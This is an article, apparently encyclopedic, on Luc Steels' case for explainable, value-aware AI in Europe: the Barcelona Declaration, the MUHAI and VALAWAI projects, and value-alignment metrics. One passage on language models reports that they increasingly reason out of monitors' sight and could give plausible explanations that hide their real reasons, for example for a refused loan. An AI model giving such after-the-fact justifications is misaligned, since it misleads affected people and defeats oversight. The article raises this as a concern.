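# Luc Steels' case for value-aware and human-centric AI in Europe

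## The Barcelona Declaration and the case for European AI, 2017 to 2018

Luc Steels (born 1952) is a Belgian artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who founded the AI laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 1983. Since 2017 he has argued that AI systems should represent human values and norms explicitly, explain their decisions and support people instead of replacing them, and that Europe should fund the research this needs. He first made this argument publicly in the Barcelona Declaration, a short text he launched in March 2017 with Ramón López de Mántaras, director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona.

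Steels studied languages and literature in Antwerp before moving into AI. In *Luc Steels*, an interview from about 2017, he recalled meeting the builders of early language-processing programs at a summer school in Pisa in 1972. Five years later he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a student of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. He then joined Schlumberger, an oil-services company, and led the group that developed the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil exploration. It was an expert system, a program that applies the knowledge of human specialists.

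Steels's Brussels laboratory, which he dates to 1982, built expert systems for industry in the 1980s and worked on small robots and Lego vehicles for much of the 1990s. In 1996 he founded Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, where he studied how a language can arise without anyone designing it. In his "naming game", one agent (a program or a robot) picks an object and says a word for it, and a second agent has to find the object. If the second agent succeeds, both strengthen the link between word and object. If it fails, the speaker may invent a new word and the listener may adopt it. The agents start with no vocabulary, and over many rounds the population settles on a shared one. His teams ran such language experiments on Sony's robot dog AIBO, among other machines.

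Steels said the money for this work ran out once it turned to grammar. In the same interview, he complained that Belgian AI had always depended on one European grant after another. That experience is relevant to the declaration's demand for funding.

### Two kinds of AI and one loan

Steels liked to explain the state of AI through decisions about prison and credit. A bank, for example, might want software to decide on loans. With knowledge-based AI, developers interview experienced loan officers and write down their expertise as concepts (income, existing debt, missed payment) and rules that connect them. The program then applies these rules to an applicant's file to reach a decision. With data-driven AI, developers collect thousands of old files, each marked with whether the borrower repaid, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a statistical model until its predictions fit those outcomes.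 A parole board could use the data-driven method with the files of former prisoners.

If a refused applicant asks why, the knowledge-based program can list the rules it applied. The data-driven program can show only a large set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason on its own. Knowledge-based AI is easier to explain, but it requires the labour of extracting and writing down what experts know. Data-driven AI avoids most of that labour, but it predicts only from past data and can be fragile. Steels gave the example of an image system that recognises a flower but reports an elephant after a minimal change to the picture.

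Hybrid AI combines the two. In the bank, a learned component might estimate from account statements how steady someone's income is, while a rule-based component makes the decision and justifies it. Steels considered this combination essential for explanations, and he later argued that explanation also requires understanding. A printout of rules would not satisfy him. In *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*, Steels and López de Mántaras (2018) wanted justifications that answer a contrastive question (why refusal and not approval?) and pick out the factors that mattered most. They admitted that knowledge-based systems needed work on this too.

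### The meeting in Barcelona

The two men held their meeting on 7 and 8 March 2017 at the CosmoCaixa science museum, under B·Debate, a programme of scientific debates. The first day was a closed workshop on whether AI was ready for large-scale use and how it was affecting society. The second day was public. The organisers had planned a manifesto beforehand, and its title already appeared in the ODYCCEUS project's *Invitation to B-debate, Barcelona 8 March 2017* (2017).

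Geffner (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, the slides for his talk, listed the limits of learning methods as "no flexibility", "no understanding" and "no explanation". The organisers' synopsis, B·Debate's *Inteligencia artificial* (2018), quotes Pierre Baldi, who was not among the meeting's listed speakers, as unbothered by the lack of explanation, because people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. Marcello Pelillo, who helped to open the workshop, held that some decisions, such as a judge's, do need an explanation. Baldi's comparison is weaker than it sounds, since a judge's neurons are as opaque as any network and the law still requires the judge to give reasons that a higher court can examine.

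Steels presented the declaration at the close, and most participants signed it. The text is dated 8 March 2017, though some accounts date it to 2018, the year of the paper.

Steels and López de Mántaras gave two reasons for writing a separate European text when the Asilomar principles and the Partnership on AI already existed. First, the other initiatives were mainly Anglo-American, and they wanted a debate within Europe. Second, social scientists, lawyers and business consultants had dominated the discussion of AI ethics, and they thought the people who build AI in Europe needed a voice in it. The first reason is about geography and does little to show what was wrong with the existing principles. The second is more substantial, because researchers knew how far the technology was from delivering the explanations that others were writing into law. Even so, a political scientist and a constitutional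 lawyer opened the workshop's session on society.

### The eight points

The declaration begins by defining its scope, which includes both knowledge-based and data-driven AI. Its signatories expected the field to reach its full potential by combining the two. The distinction matters legally because a rule about explanation that is easy for an expert system to meet may be impossible for a neural network. By 2018 the authors also worried that people were using "AI" for any kind of data analysis and blaming the field for fake news and cybercrime it had no part in.

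On **investment**, the signatories wanted European funders and companies to spend at a scale "adequate for the challenge" and to the benefit of every region. They asked for a network of laboratories with structural funding (steady money rather than project grants), trained engineers, support for start-ups, and open resources such as text collections and ontologies (formal maps of the concepts in a domain). Many such resources are specific to one language or culture, which gave Europe a reason to build its own. The demand may be right, but the signatories were AI researchers asking for more money for their own field.

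**Prudence** meant being honest about AI's limits. Knowledge-based AI needs available experts, data-driven AI needs enough good data, and a project that lacks these will disappoint or do harm. The 2018 paper also warns about miscommunication, using the example of Facebook researchers who trained programs to negotiate and saw them drift into garbled English. Newspapers reported that the company had shut the programs down for inventing a secret language, a reason the researchers had never given.

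On **reliability**, the signatories wanted a European agency, or a network of national ones, to validate AI applications before widespread use. Developers of data-driven systems normally hold back part of their data as a test set, but a good score on it does not guarantee good behaviour in the real world. Testing methods for expert systems dated from the 1980s and 1990s, but data-driven AI had no equivalent.

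The Barcelona Declaration's strictest demand is accountability. Anyone affected by an AI decision should get an explanation in language they understand and be able to challenge it with arguments. The signatories made this a precondition for deployment but conceded that data-driven systems could not meet it. Taken literally, the requirement would have kept most machine learning out of lending, insurance and parole until researchers found a way to provide such explanations.

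**Identity** concerns chatbots that pass as human. The declaration holds that people should always know whether they are dealing with a machine and be able to trace whoever is responsible for it. It suggests using watermarks, which might be mandatory. A year later Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants to make bookings and put "uh" into its sentences. After a backlash, Google promised Duplex would identify itself. Steels and López de Mántaras also called the Turing test misleading, arguing that fooling people should never be the goal of AI.

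On **autonomy**, the signatories asked for clear rules to constrain systems that act in the physical world, and for clarity about who is responsible for failures. They considered the worry that AI might overtake humans largely science fiction. On the last point, **maintaining human knowledge**, they warned against dismissing staff and replacing them with AI. Expert systems encode human expertise and data-driven systems rely on records of human behaviour, so a society that stops training experts eventually deprives both of the human knowledge they depend on.

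### Should machines complement workers?

Steels and López de Mántaras expanded the last point into a wider argument in 2018. They argued that developers should stop trying to replace workers and instead build tools, assistants and eventually "peers", because humans cope better with the unexpected while machines are better at handling patterns and large volumes of data. They also thought that the nature of work would change, and that the public debate was too fixated on the number of jobs. In support, they cited a study of several hundred Catalan firms from 2002 to 2014 and a German study covering 2011 to 2016. Both found that automation was associated with more and better-paid jobs, but their data predate today's language models.

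Their main example comes from cancer diagnosis. A top pathologist, they wrote, had an error rate of 3.4% and a deep learning system 7.5%, but the two together had only 0.52%. The figures go back to *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* by Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016), who had entered their system in a contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. That paper measured the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the probability that a pathologist or system rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

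| Reader | AUC | 1 − AUC | "Error" cited in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathologist | 0.9664 | 0.0336 | 3.4% |
| Deep learning system | 0.925 | 0.075 | 7.5% |
| Both combined | 0.9948 | 0.0052 | 0.52% |

So the percentages are shortfalls from a perfect AUC, not shares of wrong diagnoses. The share of wrong diagnoses depends on how suspicious a slide must look before the reader calls it cancer, which the AUC leaves out. Wang and colleagues used the phrase "error rate" themselves, and Steels and López de Mántaras repeated the mistake. Their "several hundred cases" also overstates the sample. The contest had 400 slides, but 270 were for training, so the comparison rests on 130 test slides and a single pathologist. The improvement is still real as measured by AUC. The system's mistakes did not correlate strongly with the pathologist's, which is when combining two imperfect readers helps.

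The review *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports results from the same contest up to November 2016. The best algorithm, from Harvard and MIT, reached an AUC of 0.994 by itself, while pathologists reached 0.966 without a time limit and 0.810 with one. The algorithm alone had almost caught up with the human-machine team in the example, leaving very little for the human to add. This is awkward for the 2018 argument, because the complementary strengths turned out to be specific to one version of one system.

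The Swedish trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* is a much better test of AI working alongside doctors. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious spots. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI.

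That partly supports Steels's position, but the same AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, puts the reduction at 44.2%. For many scans, the AI replaced the second reader. Sweden may welcome this because, as Lund University notes, breast radiologists are in short supply, but a health service with enough of them could use the same system to employ fewer. The review also covers a trial in which one radiologist working with AI detected cancer no less well than two radiologists, and so did AI alone. Whether a tool complements or replaces people depends partly on its design and partly on what an employer does with the hours it saves.

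### The demands in 2026

European law has since addressed several of the declaration's subjects. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, sets duties according to the risk a system poses.

Of the declaration's principles, the one on identity has been met most fully. Article 50 has required disclosure when people interact with an AI since 2 August 2026, a date lawmakers kept when they postponed others, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Another part of the article covers systems that generate content, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026 to certain providers whose systems were already on the market, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The declaration also called for people to be able to trace whoever runs the machine, which goes further than disclosure.

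The European Commission's *AI Act* page classes credit scoring for loans as high-risk, and one reason it gives for the law is the difficulty of finding out why an AI system made a decision. High-risk systems of this kind will have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance and human oversight from 2 December 2027, a date the 2026 amendment pushed back by 16 months. For AI inside regulated products, the date is August 2028. The EU never adopted the declaration's stricter position that a system should not be deployed if its decisions cannot be explained.

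Certification is further behind. No central European agency validates AI before release. Instead, the Act relies on technical standards, and a high-risk system that conforms to them counts as complying with the law. The Commission requested the standards in 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament timeline. Steels and López de Mántaras had warned in 2018 that certifying AI was "easier said than done". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticizes the delay, but considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the amendment only bought time.

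The declaration's documented influence is modest, and most of the evidence for it is the authors' own account. Participants discussed the declaration at a hearing of the EU's political strategy centre in Brussels. Speakers also referred to its recommendations in parliamentary hearings, and the 2018 paper cites a Belgian Senate session of May 2018. Revista IDEES, a journal linked to a think tank of the Catalan government, later described it. Resemblance alone does not show that the declaration shaped the EU's ethics guidelines of 2019 or the AI Act, and some of the resemblance has an older source. The European Parliament had called for an agency for robotics and AI in February 2017, weeks before the Barcelona meeting. The declaration describes this as a decision to create one, which the 2018 paper corrects to a recommendation. On explanations, Steels himself pointed in 2017 to EU data protection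 rules due to take effect the next year.

The EU has offered much larger sums for AI since the declaration called for investment. In 2018 the authors cited a first EU call of €20 million, which funded AI4EU, a platform for sharing data and software. They described it as "in line with" the declaration but did not claim that the declaration led to it. On 30 July 2026 the Commission offered €10 billion in public money for seven AI "gigafactories", computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. In November, after a summit in Dublin, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen estimated that Europe needs €500 billion for computing power and leading models of its own, among other things, to come from private investors and the EU's next long-term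 budget, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

Funding is now far larger than anything on offer in 2018, but the complaint that Europe lags behind has not changed. The money now goes to gigafactories, which supply computing power, the resource data-driven AI uses most. The signatories of 2017 had instead asked first for laboratories with steady funding, and they wanted the two kinds of AI to grow together.

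## Why Steels says AI must understand in order to explain itself, 2020 to 2023

The signatories of the Barcelona Declaration had demanded explanations that data-driven systems could not give. Over the next few years, Steels argued that these systems lacked understanding, and that a system can only explain a decision properly if it understands the situation it is deciding about. He sketched the idea in a position paper, *Personal Dynamic Memories are Necessary to Deal with Meaning and Understanding* (2020). He developed it most fully in "Towards Meaningful Human-Centric AI", the opening chapter of *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI* (2022), a book he edited with contributions from Blin, Morbiato and colleagues.

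The chapter starts with what human-centric AI would have to do. Steels wanted systems that:

- know the goals and intentions of their users
- give human goals and values precedence, and respect people's autonomy
- explain their reasoning in terms people understand
- take advice from people as well as learning from data
- use the meaning of human language, and don't just mimic its form
- monitor their own decisions, repair failures, and keep track of what others know and want
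- meet the ethical standards expected of people and organisations.

He admitted that all of this was far beyond the state of the art. He had also granted in 2020 that the opacity of data-driven AI is harmless in a large and growing class of applications. He objected to using such AI on people. One of his examples is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax agency used machine learning on social data and pushed many families into poverty. The example is imperfect because Steels also blamed the agency's "excessive zeal", which a program that understands families would not restrain.

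### Reactive and deliberative intelligence

Steels borrowed his main distinction, between reactive and deliberative intelligence, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who separated fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Reactive intelligence links a stimulus directly to a response, using associations learned from many examples. Deliberative intelligence builds a model of the situation, considers different hypotheses and reasons its way to an answer. Steels tied deliberative intelligence to explanation because people can put this kind of thinking into words.

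Steels classes neural networks as reactive, along with most expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which matched patterns and applied rules of thumb to reach a solution quickly. The distinction therefore does not correspond exactly to the one between data-driven and knowledge-based AI. A list of the rules a program applied was never a sufficient explanation for him, because a rule of thumb can be correct without containing the reasons it works.

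Steels wanted AI to use both reactive and deliberative systems. Reactive systems need large amounts of representative data, and deliberative systems need knowledge that experts may be unable to put into words. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program combined the two, as did AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind. In each program, learned judgement narrows the search through possible moves.

### Frank's wife tests positive

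Steels asked his readers to complete the sentence "Frank cannot come because his wife has tested positive for ...". In 2022 most people would have said "covid" at once. A program that had counted which words usually follow "tested positive for" would have said the same. Ten years earlier, Steels noted, the more likely word would have been "AIDS" or "Ebola".

A deliberative system would reach the same word through a model of Frank's situation. Steels listed nine facts for it:

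1. Frank was supposed to come to a meeting.
2. Covid is infectious.
3. There is a covid pandemic.
4. Tests can detect covid.
5. An infected person has to quarantine.
6. Quarantine means staying at home.
7. Anyone who has been in contact with an infected person has to quarantine too.
8. A husband and wife usually live together.
9. Frank's wife is therefore a high-risk contact for him.

He then gave questions that such a model could answer with some further world knowledge. He did not show how it would reach the answers, but the steps are easy to work out.

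| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| If only his wife tested positive, why can't Frank come? | They live together (8), so he is a contact (9). Contacts must quarantine (7), which means staying at home (6). | He has to stay at home as well. |
| What if the meeting is in Australia, and Frank has been there for a month while she stayed in the Netherlands? | Fact 8 no longer holds for this month, so fact 9 fails and rule 7 does not apply. | He can come. |
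| Does Frank have to be tested? | Fact 4 makes a test possible, but none of the nine makes it compulsory. | It depends on the local rules, which the model still needs. |

The question about Australia matters most because facts like "couples live together" are defaults, which the system must be able to drop when it learns something more specific. Dropping a default changes the conclusion, and the system can point to the fact that changed it. This is very close to the contrastive explanation that Steels and López de Mántaras asked for in 2018.

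A model can also prevent a bad guess. Steels's second sentence was "Soon after her marriage, Lise was even more happy because she tested positive for ...". Based on word counts, the best guess was still "covid", but a system that knows that many couples want children and that nobody is pleased to have covid would choose "pregnancy".

### From understanding to explanation

For Steels, understanding is the process of building such a model from language, observation, memories of similar situations and general knowledge. He illustrated it with an old school poster of a restaurant. Image software could outline the people and label some of the objects. Anyone looking at the poster also sees that somebody is missing from one table, because an empty chair has a plate in front of it and a napkin over the back. The missing person is probably the child's mother, who has probably gone through the door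 marked "lavabo".

The model also has to use the right concepts. Steels called a concept meaningful if it matters to what someone is trying to do. "Adult", for example, matters in law because it determines who has full legal capacity. The age differs between countries, and in Belgium a person can become a legal adult earlier by marrying. Law and custom set the boundary, so it can't be found by looking at people.

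An explanation then sets out the background knowledge and the steps that led to the conclusion, using concepts the listener shares. Steels considered the usual techniques for explaining neural networks a stopgap. Some highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, and others approximate the network with a simpler statistical model. Neither gives the kind of reasons a person would give. In an undated essay, *AI at a Crossroads*, he applied the same standard to parole. A judge tries to understand the offender's motives and social context, which takes more than statistics or "the cold application of logical rules". He concluded that AI should not be used in applications that affect human life until it can do the same.

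Even everyday understanding is hard. A recipe for linguine with lentils includes the step "Add salt and put the lid on the pan". The ingredient list does not include salt, and the recipe has not mentioned a lid. Cooks fill these gaps without noticing, but a program needs the background knowledge that kitchens have salt and pans have lids.

### Two objections

Steels considered two objections. One was that statistical training on enough data would come close enough to human intelligence for most economically valuable applications. He replied that the limits of this approach were already showing, because data-driven systems broke easily, explained themselves poorly and struggled with new situations. This was a fair description of the systems of 2022, but his reply also assumed that these limits would last, and that prediction has held up poorly.

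The other objection is that deliberative AI would be useful but nobody can supply the knowledge it needs. Researchers had tried in the 1970s and 1980s, and critics said the work stalled once it became clear how much knowledge was required. Steels answered that the situation had changed. Volunteers and web crawlers had filled enormous knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts about things and how they relate. Linguists had better tools for analysing the meaning of sentences, and improvements in machine vision had made it easier to connect a model to the real world.

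Steels acknowledged that the last improvement came from data-driven AI, so his reply supports hybrid AI much better than it supports a revival of the older methods. It also leaves unresolved a difficulty he described elsewhere in the chapter. Existing reasoning programs only work once somebody has stated the whole problem in logical form, and that is the step that requires understanding.

### MUHAI and the French Revolution

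Steels got the chance to try these ideas in MUHAI (Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI), an EU-funded project that began in October 2020. He was its scientific coordinator, and Rainer Malaka of the University of Bremen ran the project. Venice International University's *MUHAI meeting in Venice* lists Sony's Paris laboratory and universities in Amsterdam, Brussels and Namur among the other partners. The partners chose two subjects, everyday know-how such as cooking and the persistence of social inequality, according to *Human-centric AI that will understand us better* on CORDIS, the EU's research database.

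The central component was a "personal dynamic memory". It stores past experiences as narratives, which the system revises as it uses them to interpret new experiences. In the cooking system, one program analyses the recipe while another simulates the actions physically, and both consult the memory. When the system reads the same recipe again, it can use what it learned from the first simulation to reorder the tasks and avoid waiting. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI*, covers the period to March 2025. It presents the ability to explain this process as an advantage over neural networks, but includes no measurements of how good the explanations are.

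The prototype by van Trijp and Blin (2022), in *Narratives in Historical Sciences*, makes it easier to see how much of the understanding came from the machine. To help historians explain the French Revolution, they divided a narrative into three layers. The "fabula" contains the facts, the "plot" links the relevant facts by cause and effect, and the "narration" presents the plot to an audience. For instance, a ballet that opened in Bordeaux two weeks before the storming of the Bastille belongs in the fabula but not in a plot about the Revolution.

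They used Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers maintain, for the fabula and assumed that everything in it was true. They found 48 events. Wikidata usually had the type, date and place of an event but little about who took part, so they filled the gaps from the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages. They built a website for the narration, where users can move through the events and watch the network of people and places grow.

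The plot was the weak point, because Van Trijp and Blin searched the graph manually for relevant events and built the timelines and causal links by hand. By understanding, Steels mostly means deciding what matters and what caused what, and here the researchers did that themselves. The prototype shows a useful format for historical explanation, in which a reader can check which parts are recorded facts and which are the historian's conjecture, but it does not demonstrate machine understanding of the Revolution.

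A later system, described by Blin, Tiddi and colleagues in *ChronoGrapher*, automates more of the work. It searches a large knowledge graph for the smaller events that make up a larger one and adds facts extracted from text with a neural network. The researchers also gave the resulting graph to a language model and asked users to judge its answers. In an earlier version of *ChronoGrapher*, answers scored 2.85 for groundedness (how well the source information supports them) with the event graph, 2.24 with a generic graph and 1.11 with a plain prompt. The plain prompt was likely to score lowest because it supplies no source information, so the difference between the two graphs is more informative. One of the journal's reviewers asked how many questions the study had used and how the researchers had written them. The result is encouraging for hybrid AI that uses a knowledge graph to supply the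 facts and a language model to write the answer.

### Do language models reason, and do they show it?

Steels's best-known evidence against language models in the chapter comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT completed both "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with "bird". Steels concluded that it did not understand the sentence, and he predicted that this lack of robustness "will not improve with more data or with a better induction algorithm". His reasons were that there are fundamental limits to what anyone can learn from observation alone, and that a sentence's meaning is not visible in its words.

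That prediction was wrong. In July 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by solving five of its six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which a system that confused "is" with "is not" could not have done. The result doesn't show that more text alone would have been enough, because developers now also train models by trial and error. But that method is data-driven too, and Steels had ruled out better learning algorithms as well as more data.

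Steels's colleague Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), offers a possible defence of his position. In VUB's *Should universities gain greater control over AI research*, an interview published after January 2026, she attributes gold medals at mathematics olympiads to hybrid systems that propose a solution and verify it by formal rules. If she is right, the medals support Steels's view. But her explanation does not fit the 2025 gold-medal results very well, because those models worked in ordinary language without this formal verification. Dooms also points out that people reach the same results with far less training and computing power, but this difference in efficiency does not show that the models cannot reason.

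Steels makes a stronger case about factual errors. In his February 2023 talk *Promises and Limitations of Contemporary AI*, he warned that mistakes in chatbots' texts could damage the supply of reliable information. In the VUB interview he calls such errors "built into the technology itself" and expects another period of disappointment like the one that followed expert systems. A program can catch errors in a formal mathematical proof by checking each step, but most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such checker.

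His demand for explanations has held up better than his prediction. Language models don't necessarily meet it by writing out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, as many now do. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model that can do this can also give a clear and sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

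This hardly matters for a proof, which is valid or invalid however the model found it, but it matters for a refused loan. The applicant wants to know whether the bank turned her down for her debts or for her postcode, and a plausible justification written afterwards may hide the reason she would want to challenge. Greater capability does not solve this problem, because a system could be right about every borrower and still give false reasons. Steels's method would solve it in principle, since the model that produces the decision also produces the explanation, but MUHAI did not get far enough to show that this works for decisions about people.

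### A case for keeping several traditions

In January 2026 Steels, Dooms and van Trijp published *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, partly with MUHAI funding. They reject the usual story of AI as a series of breakthroughs. According to VUB (2026), Steels contributed a framework drawn from evolutionary biology and complexity theory. It treats AI as an "epistemic ecosystem" in which ideas emerge, mutate, disappear and sometimes become useful again decades later. The three trace these histories with "phylo-epistemic networks", which are family trees of ideas in which separate branches can recombine.

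From this they argue for epistemic diversity, the coexistence of different theories and methods, and they worry that generative AI is crowding out other approaches. Van Trijp gives the example of language. In the experiments he and Steels worked on, agents have to invent a shared language, whereas a language model mostly captures a language as it is at one moment.

Neural networks are the best evidence for this view. Researchers worked on them for decades before there was enough data and computing power to make them useful, and a field that had dropped them entirely would have missed the current boom. This argument holds even if data-driven AI succeeds, so it is stronger than the one Steels built on BERT. But the same history can also be read the other way. Steels says in the VUB interview that the techniques were often decades old and that what changed was scale, which he says is now far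 beyond the reach of universities. He wants universities to look twenty years ahead instead and explore new ideas with European funding. The ecosystem view gives a funder a good reason to support more than one tradition, but little help in choosing which of the neglected ones to pay for.

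## Value-aware AI and the VALAWAI project, 2022 to 2026

Understanding a situation is not enough to decide what to do about it. A hospital program, for example, could model a patient's illness perfectly and still have no way to determine how much weight to give her wishes. Steels (2024) addressed this problem in *Values, Norms and AI*, the opening chapter of the proceedings of a 2023 workshop in Kraków.

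Steels started from the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting someone's behaviour by assuming that the person has beliefs, goals and intentions. For example, a driver who sees a woman look at a bus and start running assumes she wants to catch it. Steels's "moral stance" adds the assumption that people follow norms, and that these norms reflect values. The driver therefore also expects the woman to stop at the kerb if her light is red.

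Steels thought this stance was necessary wherever AI decisions affect people's choices, well-being or rights. Medicine is the clearest case because its protocols already spell out norms. He also mentioned YouTube, whose rules forbid recommending pornography to children. He said the platform had been unable to enforce them despite a lot of effort, or perhaps its owners cared more about profit.

### Being aware of a norm and following it

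Steels arranged values, norms and outcomes in a triangle. Values are general principles such as security or fairness. Norms limit behaviour through laws, house rules or just social pressure. Outcomes are what happens when a system acts or somebody uses it. Norms should reflect values, and outcomes should satisfy both, but any of these links can fail. In the YouTube example, the norm reflects the value well enough, but the outcome violates both.

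A norm or outcome is value-aligned if it adequately reflects a value. A system is value-aware if it has a formal representation of the values that determine its behaviour, or the behaviour it expects of its users. Awareness and alignment don't guarantee each other. Someone who crosses at a red light because no cars are coming knows the norm but breaks it. Conversely, a lorry with a speed limiter obeys the limit without representing any rule.

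For Steels, a big advantage of explicit representation is that the system can explain itself. If a social media platform blocks a user, for example, a value-aware platform could tell him which community rule he broke and which value the rule protects. That would be better than a bare notice, but something still has to decide that his post counts as, say, harassment. If a neural network makes that judgement, the platform may be unable to explain why the rule applied, even though it can cite the rule.

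Steels did not believe that regulation alone could achieve this. The EU had responded to generative AI with the AI Act and more money for social scientists and lawyers to discuss ethics. He argued that trustworthy AI also requires technical work, and that Europe would lack the influence to change anything unless it invested in that work "on a much bigger scale than today". His argument repeats the Barcelona Declaration's call for investment, but the point about influence is doubtful because EU law also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, regardless of who funded their research.

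### Putting a number on a value

Steels's paper contains no mathematics. The formal measure of alignment comes from *Value alignment* (2021), by Sierra, Osman and colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, who later became his project partners. They treat a value as a preference between states of the world. Someone who values gender equality, for example, prefers a world in which men and women earn the same.

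For one person and one value v, the preference Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if that person prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. A norm n changes where actions lead. Under a 20% income tax, payday adds only 80% of a salary to someone's money. The degree of alignment is then:

**Algn(n, v) = Σ Prf(s, s′) / N**

The sum runs over every step on every path that can occur under the norm, and N is the total number of steps. Alignment is therefore the average change per step, as that person sees it. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling them at random.

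They tried the measure on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6 points, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. One norm leaves these gains untaxed. Another takes a tax of 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 points from a gain of 9.

Let x and y be the two players' totals. One of the paper's definitions of equality compares the relative gap before and after a round:

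**Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)**

Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 points each and play one round, in which Ana cooperates.

| Ben's move | Totals without tax | Prf | Totals with tax | Prf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 16 and 16 | 0 | 13 and 13 | 0 |
| Defects | 10 and 19 | −9/19 = −0.474 | 10 and 14 | −4/14 = −0.286 |
| **Alignment (average)** | | **−0.237** | | **−0.143** |

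Both scores are negative because the players start out equal and can only stay equal or become less so. Equality falls less with the tax, so the tax is better aligned with equality by 0.094. Sierra and colleagues ran the full version with 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds. On this definition of equality, the graduated tax scored highest whenever one player always made the same move. A flat tax of one third did no better than no tax because it reduces both players' totals in the same proportion.

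The ranking depends heavily on how equality is defined. If Ana cares only about her own gain, which the paper includes as one possible reading of "equality", the order reverses and having no tax ranks first. The score also omits anything the chosen value doesn't cover. Under the graduated tax, which looks best for equality, two players who cooperate keep 3 points each, the same as if both had defected, so the tax removes the reward for mutual cooperation.

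Barez and Torr (2023) adapted the measure in *Measuring Value Alignment*, and one of their examples shows another weakness. The formula measures only changes, not how good the starting point was. A car that always drives slowly stays safe, so its situation never changes and the norm of driving slowly scores 0 for safety. A norm that kept everyone in constant danger would also score 0. Barez and Torr acknowledge that their version still lacked an empirical test.

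### The VALAWAI project

VALAWAI, short for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence, was the attempt to turn these ideas into working software. Steels wrote the proposal and brought the partners together, according to DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?*, an undated interview with him. The European Innovation Council contributed €3,926,432. The Hospital del Mar Medical Research Institute (2022), which takes part along with its hospital in Barcelona, announced that Spain's national research council, CSIC, leads the project. The official aim, according to CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, is AI with a component that performs the function of human moral consciousness. The partners explicitly left new proposals for regulation to others.

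They modelled the architecture on the global neuronal workspace, a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Sierra, in *Máquinas que saben lo que importa*, describes the project's version, which has three levels:

- **C0** contains the sensors and actuators, which react quickly to the outside world.
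- **C1** combines what they report and deliberates about what to do.
- **C2** holds the values. It monitors the other two levels and can switch the connections between their modules on or off.

Sierra considers a system aware of a value if it can access a coherent representation of that value and express it in terms people understand. He does not claim that such a system would be conscious.

VALAWAI's medical application uses Hospital del Mar's care levels for patients near the end of life. Each level permits or forbids certain actions, such as resuscitation or a move to intensive care. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* describes a design in which a doctor enters the actions she is considering, and the software checks them against the rules for the patient's level and four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice. It returns "allow",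 "deny" or "unknown" for each action, and a score from −1 to 1 for each principle.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, propose to learn those scores from cases that clinicians have rated. Their algorithm then discards any action if another scores higher on one principle and at least as high on the rest. For example, three treatments might score (0.8, −0.2), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.5) for doing good and for autonomy. The algorithm would discard the third because the second scores higher on both. The doctor would then have to choose between the first, which offers more benefit, and the second, which shows more respect for the patient's wishes. This is a sensible way to avoid ranking the principles, but the paper reports no results and leaves a trial on Hospital del Mar's protocols to future work.

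### Do hospitals use it?

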